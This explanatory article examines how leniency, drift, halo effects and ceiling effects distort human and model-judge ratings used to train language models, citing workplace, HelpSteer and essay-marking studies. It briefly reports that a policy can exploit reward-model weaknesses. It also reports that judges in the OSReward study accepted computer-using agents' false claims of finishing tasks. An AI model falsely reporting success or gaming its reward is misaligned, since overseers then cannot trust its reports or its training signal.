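# Leniency Drift and Ceiling Effects in Human and Model-Graded Preference Data

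## How ratings become a training signal

Leniency drift and ceiling effects are two faults in the scores that people and AI systems give to work. Leniency drift occurs when a rater gives higher marks over time to work of the same quality. A ceiling effect occurs when work of different quality all scores at the top of the scale. Psychologists have studied such faults in human raters for about a century. These faults now matter in AI because developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on such scores. If a good answer and an excellent one get the same score, training on those scores does not steer the model towards the excellent one.

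### From a prompt to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions. They then collect judgments of its answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Liu, Shi and Sun's survey for statisticians, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes a penalty usually added to this step for moving too far from the starting model. Without it, the policy can exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

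For example, a prompt might ask why the sky is blue, and the model being trained, called the policy, writes four answers. A rater then scores or compares them. The rater may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model prompted or trained for this task. The rater's judgments become labels, and developers use many thousands of labels to train a reward model to predict such judgments. The policy then learns from the reward model's predictions. If some labels fail to capture a distinction between answers, the reward model can sometimes learn it from other examples, but it has little to learn from when the distinction is missing from all the labels.

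Much of the move to model judges is due to price. Lambert estimates that one piece of human preference data costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels have little noise and more bias. Averaging reduces noise but not bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 model judges scored student essays at least three times each, and repeated scoring made a judge's result more stable but not more accurate.

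### Scores, comparisons and what each can support

An absolute rating scores one answer on a fixed scale. Lambert's sample scale runs from 1, for an incorrect or unhelpful answer, through 3, for an acceptable one, to 5, for one that is correct, clear and notably helpful. A pairwise preference records which of two answers is better. Some forms also ask how much better, with five boxes running from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". An early project at the AI company Anthropic used eight boxes, which left no middle box for a tie. Before training the reward model, developers commonly reduce these judgments to a winner and a loser, which discards the strength of the preference. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists this loss as the main problem with pairs.

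Absolute ratings are often converted into comparisons. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a project on building preference data cheaply, a model judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, and the researchers stored the results as pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Lambert describes a simpler method that pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. A label that looks like a comparison may therefore come from two absolute ratings, in which case it inherits their faults.

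Some uses of these labels, such as training a reward model on pairs, need only the order of the answers. The usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that one answer beats the other, so adding the same amount to every reward does not change that probability, as Liu and colleagues point out. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) concludes that people need not give consistent absolute ratings. That holds when a rater compares two answers side by side, but not when someone assembles pairs afterwards from separate scores, especially if two different raters gave them.

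Other uses need the level of the score. In rejection sampling, developers generate several answers to each prompt and train the model to imitate those with the highest reward. They can keep the best answer to each prompt, which needs only the order within that prompt, or they can pool all the answers and keep those with the highest rewards overall, which also depends on the level. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. The pooled top five include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer has a reward of 0.6. If all four rewards for the fifth prompt were 0.2 higher, the best answer to each prompt would stay the same, but the fifth prompt's best answer would enter the pooled top five.

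Pass marks also depend on the level of scores, as do filters that keep every answer scoring 4 or more and charts that track a model's average score over months. The 12 judges in Sunkavalli's study had similar correlations with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Yet on one set of Brazilian essays, marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most generous judges differed by 219 points. Correlation doesn't measure that gap, which would matter to a student near the pass mark.

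In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts judge the same 150 Chinese paintings both by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. Agreement between experts, on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the rankings from comparisons and 0.697 for those from ratings. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalized the number of judgments. Similarly, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) cites a finding from survey research in 2000 that forced ranking separated people's preferences better than rating scales did. However, the comparisons of paintings could not place a landscape and a figure painting on one scale, so the researchers had to create a common scale using ratings on which the experts agreed closely.

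### The ways a rater can be off

The vocabulary for rater faults comes from psychology and educational testing. The term "lenient" dates to 1929, when it described raters whose averages were well above the middle of the scale. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) found that researchers still mostly tested for leniency in that way, and objected to it. The test assumes that average performance belongs at the midpoint, but any employer who selects and trains staff well is trying to raise it above that. Similarly, a language model may average 4.3 out of 5 because the rater is generous or because the model is good.

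*Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) defines leniency as giving scores that are consistently too high compared with other raters' scores or with benchmark scores, which a panel of experts usually sets. Severity is the opposite. The choice of comparison matters because comparing raters with one another cannot reveal leniency they all share.

Leniency drift occurs when a rater's standard becomes more generous over time. Testing specialists call the general phenomenon rater drift, or differential rater functioning over time (*Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*). In preference data, leniency drift is easy to mistake for progress because later answers tend to come from better models. A rising average rating may therefore reflect better answers, a more lenient rater, or both.

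Central tendency is the crowding of scores around the middle of the scale. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) reports that when a model rated features of conversations from 0 to 10, its ratings clustered between 5 and 7 unless the prompt discouraged this. Saal and colleagues use the term only for crowding around the midpoint, and call crowding anywhere on the scale restriction of range.

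Score compression is a related problem in which the rater uses a narrower range of scores than the real differences in quality warrant. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports that a model judge's scores fell within a narrow band on heavily curated training data, and the researchers switched to comparisons for that data. Some of the narrowing was presumably correct because curation removes the worst material, and only narrowing beyond the real reduction in quality differences counts as compression.

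The halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of an answer influences their scores for separate qualities. For example, a rater might give a warm, fluent answer a 5 for helpfulness and then a 5 for truthfulness without checking the facts. When the effect is strong, four scores contain much less information than four independent ones would.

The natural measure of a ceiling effect is the saturation rate, the share of answers that receive the maximum score. *Establishing anchor-based minimal important change values for the functional independence measure* follows a common convention in health research, which counts it as a ceiling effect when more than 15% of people reach the maximum. In *Investigation of causes of ceiling effects on working alliance measures*, Meier (2022) uses a different rule, which requires the average to be within one or two standard deviations of the maximum.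 The two rules can disagree, as they do for Meier's data on parolees' ratings of their relationship with a counselor. The average rating was 1.32 standard deviations below the maximum, which is a ceiling effect under Meier's rule, but only 13% of the parolees gave the maximum, which is too few under the 15% convention.

### A rater with an offset and a cap

A very small model is enough to show how leniency and the ceiling interact. Give each answer a true quality *q*, in the same units as a 1-to-5 scale but with no upper limit, so that an answer can be better than the top mark requires. Give each rater an offset *b*, positive for a lenient rater and negative for a severe one. The rater adds the offset to the quality, rounds to the nearest whole number and stays between 1 and 5:

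score = min(5, max(1, round(*q* + *b*)))

Now take four answers, A to D, with qualities 3.4, 4.1, 4.8 and 5.6.

| Rater's offset | A (3.4) | B (4.1) | C (4.8) | D (5.6) | Saturation rate | Pairs told apart, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 25% | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| +0.8 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 75% | 3 |
| +1.6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 0 |

On a scale with no rounding and no top, a constant offset would not change the ranking. Every answer would move by the same amount, and anyone who knew the offset could subtract it. Rounding can give different answers the same score, as when the severe rater gives both A and B a 3, but only if they are less than one point apart. The cap can merge answers any distance apart. At an offset of +1.6, it gives A and D the same score even though they are 2.2 points apart. Subtracting the offset then no longer recovers the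 original scores, because it turns all four 5s into 3.4, which is correct for A and far too low for D.

The cap also hides the drift that causes the damage. The rater's standard softens by 0.8 from each row to the next, but the average score rises from 3.75 to 4.25, 4.75 and then 5. The last increase is only half the size of the earlier ones, so someone watching the average would think the drift was slowing.

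All of this assumes that one rater applies the same standard to every answer. If the lenient rater (+0.8) scores B and the severe rater (−0.8) scores C, B gets a 5 and C gets a 4, even though C is the better answer. A single rater can produce the same reversal if their offset drifts between scoring one answer on Monday and the other on Friday.

Real ratings don't fit the simple model's even steps and constant offset exactly. In *A latent scale model to minimize subjectivity*, Qu, Kne and colleagues (2023) fitted a fuller version to trained observers' ratings of turfgrass plots on a 1-to-9 scale. Their model has a hidden quality for each plot, a severity for each rating session, and thresholds between neighboring scores that all move down when the session is lenient. It belongs to the same family as the many-facet Rasch model, the standard tool for estimating severity. The steps between scores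 were very unequal in width, and at four of the seven test sites the raters' severity varied with the seasons. The simple model's central mechanism still holds, because any scale with a top score will give answers of different quality the same rating once the threshold for that score drops below them.

### Three causes of a tie at the top

Two answers may both score 5 because the rater is lenient. B and C tie this way when the offset is +0.8, but a stricter rater, such as the one with no offset, would give them different scores.

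Even that unbiased rater gives C and D the same rating, because the scale has too few steps at the top. A severe rater would separate them but would give A and B the same rating lower on the scale. A scale with more steps above 5 would separate C and D and keep A and B distinct.

The remaining cause is that the rater doesn't notice the difference in quality. Suppose D is better than C because C's proof contains a subtle error that the rater misses. The rater then judges both answers to be of quality 5.6, and neither a stricter standard nor a longer scale will help. The rater needs more expertise, more time or a correct solution to check against.

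Raters' scores alone are not enough to determine which cause is responsible, or whether the answers really are equally good. Meier faced this problem with the parolees, where the possible causes included an insensitive scale, a wish to please, and relationships that really were good. About 44% of the parolees gave the same response to all seven questions about their counselor, compared with 10% and 17% who did so on two other questionnaires. This looks like a halo effect, but it is also consistent with people either having such a relationship or lacking one.

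Developers can run further checks using answers to a prompt. If a rater gives a 5 to an answer that experts have placed at 3, the rater's standard is generous. If the standard is sound, developers can show the rater the tied answers side by side. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) did this with a model that judges speech. Making recordings louder did not change the model's single scores, but in direct comparisons it chose the louder version at a rate of 0.591, where 0.5 would be indifference. The model had detected a difference that its scoring scale was too limited to show. Loudness adds little merit to a recording, so this result is evidence that the model can detect differences, not that it judges quality well. If a rater shows no preference even side by side, either the rater cannot detect the difference or there is none, and only a better-informed rater can settle which.

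*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that asking a model judge which answer is better gave far more dependable results than asking for a score. However, a judge may favor whichever answer comes first, and the paper found that this effect was "not small". A fair comparison therefore shows the judge each pair in both orders.

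## Why human ratings bunch near the top and shift over time

Companies rated their staff long before AI developers collected ratings of chatbot answers. In many firms, a supervisor scores each employee every year on a scale of about five grades. These scores show how people use short scales when the results have consequences.

### The workplace record

In *Subjective Performance Evaluations and Employee Careers*, Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel compared personnel records from six large companies, five of which rated staff on a five-grade scale. The table gives the percentage of ratings at each grade.

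| Employees | Years | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, US service firm | 1969–1988 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 17.1 | 50.0 | 32.2 |
| Non-managers, Italian bank | 1990–1995 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 38.0 | 45.0 |
| White-collar staff, Fokker (Dutch aircraft maker) | 1987–1996 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 81.3 | 14.1 | 0.4 |
| Staff, European drug company | 2007–2011 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 50.7 | 39.7 | 6.9 |
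| Staff, European service firm | 2004–2009 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 42.2 | 47.4 | 7.7 |

The two lowest grades account for 0.8% to 4.2% of ratings. The two highest always account for more, from 14% at Fokker to 83% at the bank. The sixth company's scale had 18 grades, but 93% of its ratings fell on six, so a longer scale does not guarantee that supervisors will use all of it.

Ratings do not always bunch at the top of the scale. Only the American firm and the bank had a ceiling effect under the 15% convention. Fokker's ratings clustered at the middle grade, even though strict rules tied pay to them. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) describe the usual pattern in published studies as a peak at the middle grade or one above it, with far more employees above the middle than below. Supervisors in most of these firms therefore seldom used the top of the scale.

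Low ratings could be rare because poor performance is rare, and Frederiksen and colleagues found that employees with low ratings were more likely to leave. Performance is a less convincing explanation for how ratings vary with experience. At the American firm, the average rating fell from 4.33 for people in their first ten years of work to 3.83 for those with more than thirty. At the Italian bank, it rose from 4.76 to 5.59 on a scale from 2 to 6. Frederiksen and colleagues consider it implausible that experience affects productivity so differently in different firms. They conclude that a rating is best read as a ranking among colleagues with similar experience, so a beginner and a veteran who both get a 4 may not be performing equally well.

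Leniency is easier to identify when researchers have a separate measure of the work. Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations*, had several such measures for call center employees. At the same measured performance, supervisors gave higher ratings in smaller teams. There was also some evidence that they gave better ratings to people they had evaluated before, which would produce leniency drift as a working relationship lengthens. In *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017) found that supervisors at a Scandinavian service firm varied widely in how they rated subordinates of similar quality.

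### Generosity that raters choose

Some leniency is deliberate. A supervisor may know that an employee's work deserves a 3 and give a 4 because the employee's pay depends on it. Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, tested a model of this choice, building on earlier work in economics. In simplified form, the supervisor's best rating is:

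rating = best estimate of performance + (concern for the worker × worker's gain per point) ÷ concern for accuracy

The second part works like the offset in the simple rater model. It grows when a higher rating is worth more to the worker, and it shrinks when the supervisor has more reason to be accurate.

In the experiment, 780 online workers each typed the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Other participants, acting as supervisors, each rated one worker from 0 to 100. An accurate rating was the percentage of images the worker had typed correctly. Most supervisors saw the worker's result on only one page, along with the distribution of results for all workers. In some groups the rating set the worker's bonus of up to $2, which the experimenters paid. The supervisors knew this, but they were anonymous and would not work with the worker again.

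Without a bonus, ratings averaged 43.2 and true scores 42.6, so there was almost no leniency. With a bonus, ratings averaged 51.5 for workers whose true scores averaged 42.8. Among supervisors who had seen the same result, the bonus added 9.7 points, and it added about as much for weak workers as for strong ones. (When Rilke and Sliwka later gave a language model the same information, the bonus had no effect on its ratings.)

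An employer could subtract 9.7 points from every rating, but the ratings also became less informative. They explained 18% of the variation in true performance without a bonus but only 7.5% with one. In the model, this happens because supervisors differ in generosity and the employer cannot tell how much of a rating reflects generosity and how much reflects performance.

Paying supervisors for accuracy removed about two thirds of the leniency that the bonus had caused and raised the share of variation explained from 7.5% to 13.4%. Without the bonus, there was little leniency to remove, so accuracy pay had no significant effect on the average rating.

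Kusterer and Sliwka measured how much each supervisor cared about other people's earnings. They found no evidence for their prediction that the more caring supervisors would inflate ratings most when a bonus was at stake. These supervisors spent longer on the task, and their ratings were more accurate on average. Kindness towards workers in general may therefore harm ratings less than attachment to a particular worker, though the experiment was anonymous and could not test the effect of such attachment.

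Supervisors may also rate leniently to avoid a bad reaction from workers. When workers could reward or punish their supervisors in a later stage of the experiment, they punished ratings below their actual performance and rewarded ratings above it. Kusterer and Sliwka also cite a 1997 meta-analysis by Jawahar and Williams, which found that ratings for pay or promotion were more lenient than ratings for research or feedback.

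Most of these motives are weak when people rate a language model's work, because a chatbot has no bonus to lose and does not confront its raters. The experiment's closest counterpart to AI labeling is the condition with no bonus, which produced almost no leniency. But if an employer removes labelers who often disagree with their colleagues, labelers have a reason to give the score that others are likely to give. That could narrow the range of scores even if they have no wish to be kind.

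### Errors that raters do not choose

Ratings can also be compressed because the rater knows too little. In Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, some supervisors saw only one page out of ten, and the pages had different time limits, so a very good or bad result might have been luck. A sensible supervisor would therefore estimate performance as closer to the group's average than that one page suggested. In the groups with a bonus, each extra point of observed performance raised the rating by about 0.5 points when supervisors saw one page, and by about 0.7 when they saw four.

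Supervisors who saw four pages were not significantly less lenient. Their ratings were only about 1.2 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be chance. This counts against another theory of leniency, in which supervisors hate underrating someone more than overrating them, and so add a larger margin when they are unsure.

Someone rating a long proof or a legal answer that they cannot fully check would likewise be cautious and score it near the usual level for such answers, whether it is correct or subtly wrong. If most answers usually score 4, the ratings will bunch near the top of the scale.

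Inconsistency, by contrast, widens the spread of ratings. In the condition with no bonus or accuracy pay, the standard deviation of the ratings was about 25 points, compared with 16 for true performance. Supervisors who had seen the same result often gave very different ratings. A wide spread therefore doesn't prove that raters are distinguishing good work from bad.

### Scores for AI answers

Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets contain human ratings of AI answers on a scale from 0 to 4. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people rated 37,120 answers. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 raters and kept 21,362 answers, each rated by at least three of them.

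| Dataset and quality rated | Average (0–4) | Standard deviation | Share with the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, helpfulness | 2.79 | 0.98 | 9–39% |
| HelpSteer, coherence | 3.30 | 0.77 | 39–49% |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness | 2.87 | 1.27 | 31–54% |
| HelpSteer2, coherence | 3.64 | 0.65 | 69–73% |

The last column follows from the two before it, given that final scores are whole numbers. For example, an average of 3.64 is possible only if at least 64% of answers scored 4, because every other answer scored 3 or less. The standard deviation further narrows the range of possible percentages.

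Coherence ratings in HelpSteer2 show a clear ceiling effect. Their correlation with helpfulness also fell, from 0.63 in the first dataset to 0.50 in the second, as expected when most answers get the same coherence score. Wang and colleagues attribute the high scores to stronger models, which no longer have difficulty writing coherently. That is plausible, but the raters, procedure and prompts also changed. Without a set of answers rated by both groups of raters, we can't tell how much of the rise came from more lenient rating.

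Helpfulness ratings are further from the top of the scale. Between the two datasets, their spread widened and their average barely rose, although the later answers came from stronger models. However, the correlation between helpfulness and correctness reached 0.94. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly all answers are coherent, helpfulness depends on factual accuracy, but a halo effect would also produce a correlation this high.

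The HelpSteer2 raters also compared the two answers to each prompt, as *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports. The second answer had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, while the other 26.8% were tied. The comparison had no option for a tie between two valid answers. When the helpfulness scores were equal, raters still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, so they evidently saw differences that were lost on the five-point scale.

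More raters per answer would reduce the effect of any one rater's generosity, but not the effect of generosity that all the raters share. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended questions, also on a five-point scale.

### How a standard moves

Ratings can change within a session because raters get tired or get used to the task. These causes are hard to separate, since both can make people work faster. Ratings can also change between sessions, when a rater returns after a week with a slightly different idea of what a 4 means.

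Rating standards can shift suddenly when the instructions change. During the HelpSteer2 project, Wang and colleagues clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as whether an answer's coherence depends on earlier turns in the conversation. An answer that contradicts an earlier turn might score 4 for coherence if raters judge it alone and 2 if they consider the whole conversation. A dataset that combines scores from before and after such a change mixes two standards.

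Raters also judge an answer against the ones they have just seen, so an average answer looks good after ten poor ones. The HelpSteer2 project made use of this by having raters score the two answers to a prompt one after the other. In an early analysis, Wang and colleagues found that this helped raters give scores that reflected the gap between the two answers. It does not stop a rater's standard from shifting between one prompt and the next.

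As models improve, raters see better answers every day, and an answer that once seemed excellent may come to seem ordinary. Raters can therefore become stricter over months, and average ratings can stay flat even when answers improve. This could explain why helpfulness ratings rose only slightly between the two HelpSteer datasets, but so could harder prompts.

### Evidence from labeling projects

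Three recent papers examine changes in labelers over time. They measure different things, and none of them demonstrates leniency drift in preference data.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three native speakers of Setswana, a language of southern Africa, label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 labels during training to 1.7–1.9 by the last two batches, most clearly for two of the three people. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot" labeling.

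The increase is real but small. With the final dataset's mix of labels, a random order would produce runs of about 1.6 identical labels, so a change in the mix of tweets could account for some of the increase. The fall in agreement may also have causes other than tiredness. The labelers worked much faster after the first batch, but agreement fell most sharply later, after their speed had leveled off. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for those labeled more than a day apart. The later batches took longer, partly because of university deadlines, so the effect of the delay is hard to separate from that of other changes.

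These results suggest inattention and unstable standards. They do not show leniency, because falling agreement does not indicate whether labels for tweets of the same kind became steadily more favorable.

Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, looked at people who had sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck. They identified nine who passed the official attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Attention checks can therefore miss a large decline. We can't estimate how common such declines are from these nine people, because the researchers selected them for their falling accuracy, and some people will do worse in the second half by chance. We also can't use their errors as evidence of leniency, because choosing the wrong category for a photograph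 is neither generous nor severe.

Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The radiologists may have become stricter about what to clear, or their attention may have failed and their judgment become worse. Telling these apart also requires knowing whether they caught more cancers, which would point to a stricter standard.

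The paper closest to AI preference data offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress or distressing material may change which answers people prefer. They adapt the Bradley-Terry model by letting each answer's score depend on the rater's state:

P(A preferred to B, in state *s*) = σ(score of A in state *s* − score of B in state *s*)

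Here σ is the curve that turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Leniency drift that raises both scores equally cancels out, but if the rater begins to favor short or comforting answers, the difference changes. Raters who work under the same conditions may shift in the same direction, and averaging their labels would not remove that shared bias.

Testing for leniency drift in preference labeling would require knowing who gave each label, when, and what they had seen beforehand. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that public datasets often include times but do not reliably identify raters, and usually lack records of workload or earlier tasks. They add that most public evidence of strain comes from people who review harmful content, and less comes from people who compare chatbot answers. For now, leniency drift is a reasonable suspicion, based mainly on evidence from other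 kinds of rating.

### What training can and cannot fix

Early rater training programs warned people about leniency and halo effects and told them to spread their scores out. *Effects of Rater Training* (Bernardin and Pence, 1980) found that this made ratings less lenient but also less accurate, because people had learned to produce scores that looked right. A more successful method, called frame-of-reference training, has raters practice on sample work and compare their scores with those of experts. *Rater Training for Performance Appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994), a review of many experiments, found that this method improved accuracy the most.

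Behaviorally anchored scales build part of rater training into the form. Each grade has a description of concrete behavior, so a 3 might mean "answers the question but omits an important exception" instead of "satisfactory". These scales give raters a common vocabulary, but their effect on scores has been modest. Landy and Farr concluded in *Performance Rating* (1980) that decades of work on rating formats had brought little improvement over simpler scales.

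The HelpSteer projects combined the two approaches. Raters for the first dataset had guidelines with criteria for every score, saw worked examples, and took a course followed by a test on 35 answers. The second project based its guidelines and screening on the first, but its raters' initial agreement was only 0.47 for helpfulness and 0.17 for coherence, on a measure where 1 is perfect. These figures later rose to 0.71 and 0.39. Clearer guidelines probably helped, but the project also dropped unreliable raters and kept only the three closest ratings when an answer had five, which raises agreement even if nobody's judgment improves. In all, it discarded about half of the ratings. The Setswana labelers also had training, with two rounds of practice and discussion, but their agreement fell over the following weeks.

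Training works best when raters misunderstand what a grade means, but it doesn't give a supervisor a reason to withhold a bonus from someone they want to help. Paying supervisors for accuracy gave them a reason in Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment, and they cite evidence from companies that committees that review supervisors' ratings also tend to reduce leniency. For labelers, the equivalent is to check some of their scores against answers of known quality throughout a project, because their standards can change after they pass an initial test.

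## Where model judges are lenient and where they are severe

Many model judges are lenient, even though they lack the motives that can make supervisors generous, such as pleasing an employee or protecting a bonus. Their leniency is limited to some kinds of work. They approve faulty feedback, weak research plans and failed computer tasks, but most of those tested on school essays marked more harshly than people did. Some judges overrate weak work and underrate strong work on the same task.

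### Executives, job applicants and typists

Rilke and Sliwka ran three studies with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave it more objective evidence in each. In the first, it rated the 2024 performance of S&P 500 chief executives. The prompt contained only the executive's and company's names and a scale from 1 ("unsatisfactory") to 5 ("outstanding"). About 60% of executives received the middle grade, "meets expectations", and almost none received a 1 or a 2.

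Those ratings are not clearly wrong, because most executives of large companies may well meet expectations. Rilke and Sliwka tried a second scale, on which a 5 meant the best fifth of S&P 500 executives and a 1 meant the worst fifth. Correct ratings would put 20% of executives in each grade. The model gave a 1 to one executive (0.2%) and a 2 to 3.4%. Its average rating rose because the number of 4s and 5s increased more than the number of 1s and 2s. When the model rated five executives in one prompt, the ratings spread out further, but only 0.8% of executives received a 1.

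In the second study, GPT-5-mini wrote short applications for three junior jobs at five set levels of quality, and a separate copy rated them without being given the levels. With the ordinary labels, applications from the bottom fifth mostly received a 2 or a 3, and those from the next fifth mostly a 3 or a 4. Strong applications received more accurate ratings. When the model used the scale based on fifths and rated five applications together, about 20% received each grade, which is the correct share.

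The same model wrote and rated these applications, which weakens the evidence a little. A fluent model may be poor at writing truly bad applications, so some of the generous ratings may have been fair.

For the third study, Rilke and Sliwka reused the typing results from Kusterer and Sliwka's experiment. The model received the same information as the supervisors who had seen only one page. On the scale based on fifths, it sorted the workers well, even when it rated them one at a time. With the ordinary labels, it was much less lenient than before but still gave 56.5% of workers the middle grade. The prompt included how each worker compared with the others, but not how good a result had to be to exceed expectations.

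The model also predicted each worker's overall percentage of correct images. Its ratings closely followed this line:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page it saw

A worker with 3 of 10 images correct therefore received about 36, which lies between the 30% on the page and the group's average of 42.5%, as a sensible estimate should. The line almost matched the best straight-line prediction the data allowed. Human supervisors with no bonus at stake would have given the same worker about 35 on average, but their ratings varied widely, while the model's hardly varied. The model's ratings were about 9 points closer to workers' true performance than those supervisors' ratings, and about 13 points closer than the ratings supervisors gave when a bonus was at stake.

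This task is close to arithmetic, since the prompt supplied the average and the spread. The result shows that GPT-5-mini does not inflate every rating it gives, but it is weak evidence of how well the model would rate an essay or a proof.

### Accepting work that should fail

Developers often need only a verdict from a judge, such as whether an answer is good enough to keep. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested such verdicts by having 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. All 14 models then judged the feedback as valid or invalid. Invalid feedback included wrong corrections and comments on code that did not exist in the student's program. Human experts checked the feedback from six of the models.

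Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy obscures this failure because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. In 1,000 comments, about 925 would be valid and 75 invalid. A judge at exactly those two rates would accept 888 of the valid comments and catch about 19 of the invalid ones, so it would be right about 91% of the time. A judge that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

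The lenient judge would still be useful for estimating how often a model's feedback is valid, because it accepts 94.4% of the comments, close to the 92.5% that are valid. But it would be a poor filter, because it would accept 56 of the 75 invalid comments.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, was the exception. It caught 53.5% of the invalid comments, the most of any judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the least of any judge. It distinguished valid from invalid comments better than the other judges did, yet its labels would imply that only about 81% of the 1,000 comments were valid. The better judge therefore depends on whether a developer wants to filter out invalid comments or estimate how many are valid.

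Even a simple majority vote of all 14 judges caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback, because they tended to err in the same direction.

Failures were rare in that study, but judges can also be lenient when failures are common. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges of computer-using agents, which are AI systems that operate websites, phones and desktop software to carry out tasks. Human reviewers labeled 1,019 attempts, of which 57% had failed. The judges accepted failed attempts far more often than they rejected successful ones, especially when the agent declared that it had finished. On a set of 284 mostly difficult cases, the average judge was right 52% of the time and the best was right less than 70% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that judges relied more on the agent's account of its work than on the screenshots, so their leniency may have come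 from believing false reports rather than from low standards.

A stricter standard helps only if the judge can tell good work from bad. In *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 models judged whether the experiments in 1,099 research proposals could properly test their hypotheses. The proposals came from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and left out the results. The models approved 91.8% of the proposals from papers that reviewers had rated sound, but also 74.0% of those from papers rated unsound. The reviewers had seen the full papers, so Ho and colleagues also asked 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers considered unsound.

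Ho and colleagues then told the models to assume that a proposal was unsound unless it was clearly strong.

| Instruction | Sound proposals approved | Unsound proposals approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.8% | 74.0% | 17.8 points |
| Harsh | 36.2% | 19.9% | 16.3 points |

Approval rates for sound and unsound proposals both fell by more than 50 points, but the difference between them hardly changed. The models had become much stricter without becoming better at recognizing unsound proposals. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the strictest and rejected every proposal.

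However, when Ho and colleagues inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate under the standard instruction fell from 77% to 1%. Its leniency therefore applies to subtler flaws, which it either missed or did not treat as serious enough to withhold approval.

### Harsh essay markers

The clearest evidence of severity comes from Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking. Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, writing down the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the scores. Pre-registration makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because of its result.

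The 12 judges were models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba. They scored 2,377 essays, of which 977 were practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and 1,400 were English essays from four sets in a public collection released in 2012. Every judge scored every essay, except for one model that became unavailable before the English essays were scored. Differences between the judges therefore cannot come from some judges receiving better essays, a common problem in studies of human raters.

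Judges gave each Brazilian essay five scores from 0 to 200, for a total out of 1,000. Eleven of the 12 judges were harsher on average than the human reference scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest, at 189 points below the reference, and Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge, at 30 points above it, a spread of 219 points. Nova 2 Lite, one of the 11 harsh judges, was only 23 points below the reference, too little to count as a clear difference under the audit's rules.

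The human scores used as the reference are uncertain, because they came from websites where students submit practice essays and the dataset does not identify the markers. If the markers were generous, the models were less harsh than they appear. The 219-point spread among the 12 judges would not change, because any error in the reference shifts them all equally.

The English essays provide a firmer reference because two trained people scored each one. Their averages differed by no more than 1% of the scale. All 11 remaining judges were harsher than these people on all four sets, by 1% to 42% of the scale. The table shows six of the judges. Negative numbers show how much harsher a judge was than the human scorers, as a percentage of the scale.

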